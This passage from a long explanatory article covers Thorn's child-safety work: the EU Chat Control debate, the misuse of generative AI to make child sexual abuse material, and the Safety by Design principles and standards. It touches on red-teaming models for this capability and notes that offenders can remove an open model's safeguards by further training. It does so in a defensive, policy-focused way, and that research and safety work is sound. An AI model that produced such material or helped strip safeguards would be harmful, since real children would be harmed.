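In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could require companies to search private messages for abuse material. Opponents, who call it Chat Control, object to searching the messages of people not suspected of a crime, however accurate the software is. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and one of the plan's leading critics, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning.

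ECLAG (2025), a coalition of child-safety groups that supports the law, replies that detection software doesn't "read" messages but only looks for matches. This describes hash matching well, since it reveals nothing about a picture that isn't on the list. The argument is much less convincing for a text classifier, which has to analyze innocent conversations to classify them as innocent.

In its position paper on the proposal, Thorn calls detection an "irreplaceable" part of protecting children and asks the EU to recognize companies' voluntary efforts. Thorn's *A new child safety gap in Europe and why it matters everywhere* adds that European privacy rules apply to EU citizens' data anywhere in the world, so if the EU doesn't permit detection, companies may have to limit it elsewhere too, and police in other countries would lose leads.

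End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, also makes abuse material harder to detect. Thorn's co-founder, the actor Ashton Kutcher, promoted homomorphic encryption to the European Parliament as a way to detect abuse without looking at the image. This technique lets software analyze data while it remains encrypted. Kutcher made the privacy problem sound closer to a solution than Thorn had in a policy paper months earlier, which said that current devices lacked the processing power to use the technique at scale.

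Critics also question Thorn's motives. EDRi's policy chief, Diego Naranjo, called the proposal a product of lobbying by companies and law enforcement, according to Meyer (2023) in Fortune. Thorn replied that it makes no profit from Safer and was offering policymakers expertise they could not get elsewhere. Even if both points are true, Thorn has a financial interest, because customers' payments cover the whole cost of its work for platforms and compulsory detection would probably bring more customers.

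The EU has since moved away from the original plan. In July 2026 it adopted a temporary law that allows voluntary scanning until April 2028. The law exempts end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators have provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law as well. They have yet to agree on whether companies may look for new images and grooming, or on whether a judge must first approve searches of specific targets. If the final law covers only known images, platforms could still match hashes in Europeans' private messages but could not use Thorn's classifiers there. The next round of talks is due on 8 December.

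## Work on preventing abuse through generative AI

Portnoff's work on generative AI starts a step earlier than Thorn's detection tools, with the companies that build and distribute the models offenders use.

### The 2023 paper with Stanford

In June 2023 Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied the misuse of online services, published *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023). Portnoff wrote it with David Thiel of Stanford and Melissa Stroebel, who leads research at Thorn. They found that advances in open-source image models had made computer-generated pornography increasingly realistic, and that people were using the same models and techniques to produce CSAM. They expected images indistinguishable from photographs to be common "in the very near future".

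At that point the problem was still small. In a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), Thorn reported that in June 2023 photorealistic AI images made up less than 1% of the CSAM files shared in a sample of offender communities. The joint report was therefore largely a warning. It predicted that the problem would probably get worse unless many different groups stepped in, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation*.

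*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) rejects the argument that AI images do less harm because nobody has to abuse a child to make them. One reason it gives is that many of the images show real children. Offenders make new images of known survivors, sexualize pictures of children who had not been abused before, and use the results for grooming and blackmail. Images of invented children are also harmful because investigators may spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist.

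Fortune (2026), citing the Internet Watch Foundation, reported a 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM. *AI is being used to abuse children* gives a rise of 26,385% in AI-generated videos in 2025, or about 265-fold, so both figures probably describe the same videos. Such a large increase usually means that the starting number was tiny, and it indicates little about the total. Stroebel told Fortune that any such figure is "the tip of the iceberg" because it covers only detected or reported material.

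On Pondering AI, Portnoff cited a 1,000% rise in NCMEC's reports involving generative AI, but these still made up less than half a percent of all reports.

Portnoff's 2025 slides also cite a Thorn survey in which 1 in 10 minors knew of cases where their peers had used generative AI to make explicit images of other children. Far fewer may have done it themselves, since a whole school can know about a single case. According to the slides, 11% of the sexual extortion reports to NCMEC that described the offender's tactics involved threats using fake sexual images, which allow offenders to blackmail children who have never sent anyone a picture.

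### Two ways a model gains the ability

Portnoff says a model can become able to produce CSAM in two known ways. One is that its training data contains enough abuse material for it to learn the concept. The other is compositional generalization, a model's ability to combine things it learned separately. For example, a model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut on a horse, even if no such picture was in its training data. In the same way, a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contained none.

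There is good evidence that abuse material has got into training data. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known CSAM images in an open dataset used for popular image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Marketplace put the number at more than 1,000. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, replied that it had trained its models on a filtered part of the dataset.

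The discovery doesn't show how much those images contributed to the models' ability to generate abuse imagery. A large collection of pictures from the web will also contain children and pornography, so a model could have learned from the abuse images themselves or combined concepts it learned separately, which is called compositional generalization. Removing every abuse image from a dataset would not prevent the latter.

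### Safety by Design in three stages

Safety by Design, the project Portnoff leads for Thorn and All Tech Is Human, launched in April 2024. She credits Australia's eSafety team with the original framework, and told Marketplace that the new project added detail on this misuse of generative AI.

Portnoff is listed first among the accompanying paper's 14 authors. Three more came from Thorn, including Michael Simpson, and three from All Tech Is Human: David Polgar, Rebekah Tweed and Renee Cummings. The other seven worked for companies, including Amazon's cloud division, Stability AI and Civitai, a site that hosts other people's models. Their involvement made the advice more practical, but it also meant some companies helped write rules for themselves.

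The paper recommends 23 measures across the development, deployment and maintenance of a model. During development, companies should scan their training data for CSAM, remove any they find and report it where the law requires. To limit compositional generalization, developers of open-source models should try to keep pictures of children out of any training set that includes adult sexual content.

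The paper recommends this separation only for open models, presumably because a company that runs its own model can also filter users' requests and the model's outputs. It acknowledges that too much data cleaning could make a model worse at harmless tasks. For example, a model trained without images of children will be worse at illustrating a children's book.

Deployment covers release and hosting. Companies that run their own models should check users' requests and the model's output for abuse. They should also test each model before release and hold back any that can produce CSAM, whether on request or by accident, until they have fixed it. When a fix isn't practical, the paper allows a company to run the model on its own servers, where it can filter requests, but not to offer it for download. Nobody should host a model built specifically to produce CSAM.

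Sites that host other people's models may be unable to test every upload. The paper lets them rely instead on the developer's written answers to questions about child safety, such as whether the training data mixed adult and child imagery. This should help with careless developers, though dishonest ones can give false answers.

The maintenance stage deals with models and services already in circulation. Search engines should remove links to "nudifying" services, which turn a photograph of a clothed child into a sexual image. Hosting sites should find known abuse models by comparing file hashes with a list, such as the one Thorn has compiled. These hashes match only exact copies, so the method is less robust than the image matching that platforms use for CSAM.

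The paper suggests that companies consider requiring people to log in for high-risk uses, and it lists identity documents among the possible checks. Better records would help police trace an offender, but they would also reduce everyone else's privacy, much as message scanning does.

### What the companies reported

The Benton Institute's *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* lists ten companies that committed to the principles at the launch: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Hugging Face, Inflection and Teleperformance contributed to the paper but were not on that list.

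Each company also promised to publish its progress. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) sums up the first year. Companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and removed hundreds of models built to create child abuse imagery. Several filtered their training datasets. Companies also sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected CSAM, though these included material that was not AI-generated.

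Thorn concluded that Safety by Design is effective when companies apply it rigorously, but the figures don't establish that, because they came from the companies and Thorn did not check them. A count of blocked attempts is also hard to interpret without the number that succeeded, and some companies may have blocked such requests before they signed. The results show that companies can carry out many of the measures, and the removal of abuse models is a clear gain.

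Thorn's update also listed gaps. Some companies had cleaned their data with general filters for adult content, which can miss CSAM. More companies needed a plan for compositional generalization. Almost no open-source releases included a durable way to identify the model's output as AI-generated. Thorn also saw no meaningful safeguards against the use of AI agents to automate sexual extortion or coding models to build nudifying apps.

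Portnoff is hopeful about the industry's progress. On Pondering AI, she said that many of the companies had begun to remove abuse material from their training data, and that the AI industry was learning faster than social media companies had. Scanning an enormous dataset is difficult, but she regards it as an engineering problem that companies can solve if they give it enough money and priority.

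### Testing a model without making the material

To find out whether a model can produce CSAM, a developer would normally try to make it do so, a practice called red teaming. On Pondering AI, Portnoff said that US law prohibited this even for safety testing. The law may have changed since then, but the problem remained in October 2025, when Thorn was asking governments to allow "safe partnerships for red-teaming".

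Portnoff recommends that developers instead test separately whether a model can depict children in harmless pictures and whether it can produce adult sexual content. Some companies assume that a model able to do both can also produce CSAM and needs more work before release.

This is a sensible precaution but a rough test. The Safety by Design paper notes that researchers still don't fully understand when models combine concepts, so a model could have both abilities and still be unable to combine them. The larger weakness is that the test can't show whether a safeguard works. If a company leaves both abilities in place and trains the model to refuse abusive requests, it still has to find out how often the model fails to refuse.

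The paper describes another option that is closer to a direct test. A developer could connect the image model to a CSAM classifier so that the combined system returns only a score and never displays a picture. The result would depend on how well the classifier recognizes AI-generated material. The paper also advises developers to consult lawyers, since even attempting to generate CSAM may break local law.

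Developers also face legal risk if they don't test their models. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) finds that developers, researchers and company representatives may be criminally liable when users generate CSAM with their models. Liability can depend on the model's intended purpose and the company's moderation policies. Punishing careless releases gives companies a good reason to test, so it makes little sense for another law to forbid the most informative test.

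Even with legal permission, nobody could test every model by hand. Portnoff said hosting sites sometimes receive thousands of new models in a day. She would like a tool that could determine from a model's internal workings, ideally from its weights (the numbers learned in training), whether it was trained on CSAM or could produce it. She called this "blue sky" research, though people are working on it.

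### Open models and companies that never sign

Portnoff says that open models are the hardest case for Safety by Design. Even if an open-source developer follows every recommendation, a technically skilled offender could still undo the protections after release by training the model further. She thinks preventing this will take a research breakthrough in making models that stay safe when other people modify them.

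Until then, cleaning an open model's training data can make abuse harder but can't rule it out. It also doesn't affect older models that people have already downloaded, which no company can recall. So even if every current developer adopts better practices, the problem will shrink slowly.

Another objection to voluntary commitments is that the worst actors, such as those who build nudifying apps or models for producing CSAM, are unlikely to sign them. Portnoff accepts that some companies will ignore commitments and standards, and says governments will have to make them act.

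The principles can also help limit the spread of abusive tools, whose makers usually need other companies to reach users. If search engines stop listing a nudifying service and hosting sites refuse its models, fewer people will find it. Portnoff told Pondering AI that her working group began with AI developers and then realized it also needed search engines and social media companies.

This approach fits her view that responsibility depends on how much power someone has to prevent harm, rather than how much harm they have caused. A search engine that had no part in building a nudifying app can still do more than almost anyone to keep it from new users. Her view is a good way to decide who should act first, but it gives less guidance on how much privacy or usefulness they should give up to do so.

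Search and hosting are among the weakest areas so far. Thorn found in 2025 that search engines did not consistently remove abusive tools from their results and that sites hosting other people's models did not consistently check uploads. Pressure on those companies would probably restrict the worst tools more than further promises from developers who already take the problem seriously.

### From promises to rules

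Portnoff wants outsiders to check the work of companies' in-house safety teams, rather than let companies "grade their own homework". She still values those teams because they can respond quickly. Her model is computer security, where experts agree on a standard and independent auditors certify the companies that meet it.

An auditor first needs a standard to check against, and Thorn has been trying to create one through IEEE, an engineering organization known for standards such as Wi-Fi. IEEE SA, its standards arm, approved the project, P3462, on 21 March 2024. The draft covers the same three stages as the Safety by Design paper. Thorn led the effort to set up the working group, which Portnoff's colleague Simpson chairs. In September 2025 the group voted to send the draft to a ballot.

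P3462 still seems to be a draft. It was not among the new standards that IEEE SA (2026) approved in February, nor is it on IEEE SA's later lists through 17 September. IEEE SA's *Enabling Trustworthy Digital Experiences for Children* also lists it without the approval year given for finished standards. Even after approval, it will be a recommended practice, which companies can ignore unless a law or a customer requires it.

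Thorn has also advised governments. In the United States, it gave early feedback on NIST AI 100-4, a National Institute of Standards and Technology document on the risks of synthetic content. Thorn and All Tech Is Human had already sent the institute some of their main recommendations when the Safety by Design paper was nearly finished, according to Thorn's written comment.

Thorn, a civil society group, was one of many contributors to the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. By its own account, its input helped secure requirements that companies document how they remove CSAM from training data and treat such material as a systemic risk. These requirements would go further than the 2024 promises. Thorn (2025) later announced that it had written a safety protocol with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The protocol covers training, release, hosting and moderation.

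Portnoff presented the IEEE, NIST and EU work in her 2025 slides as the next phase of Safety by Design. Thorn's accounts credit the organization and don't specify what she contributed to each document. Her role is clearer in the academic version of the project. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff, Saade and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Springer's *AI and Ethics Handbook*, lists her first among 15 authors, including Simpson. The chapter, published in August 2026, extends the subject to protecting children and young people more generally.

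Companies have continued to publish their own plans. OpenAI, one of the original ten, released a policy framework on child exploitation in April 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* (2026). Such plans can be useful, but companies can change them.

Portnoff wants regulation to cover how companies build models as well as what people make with them. She supports laws against abusive synthetic images, but considers them reactive because they apply only after someone has made the image. On Pondering AI, she said she hoped regulators could use a safety assessment to decide whether a company may release a model, as they do for some other products. For CSAM, the assessment would have to be reliable and legal for the assessors to carry out.
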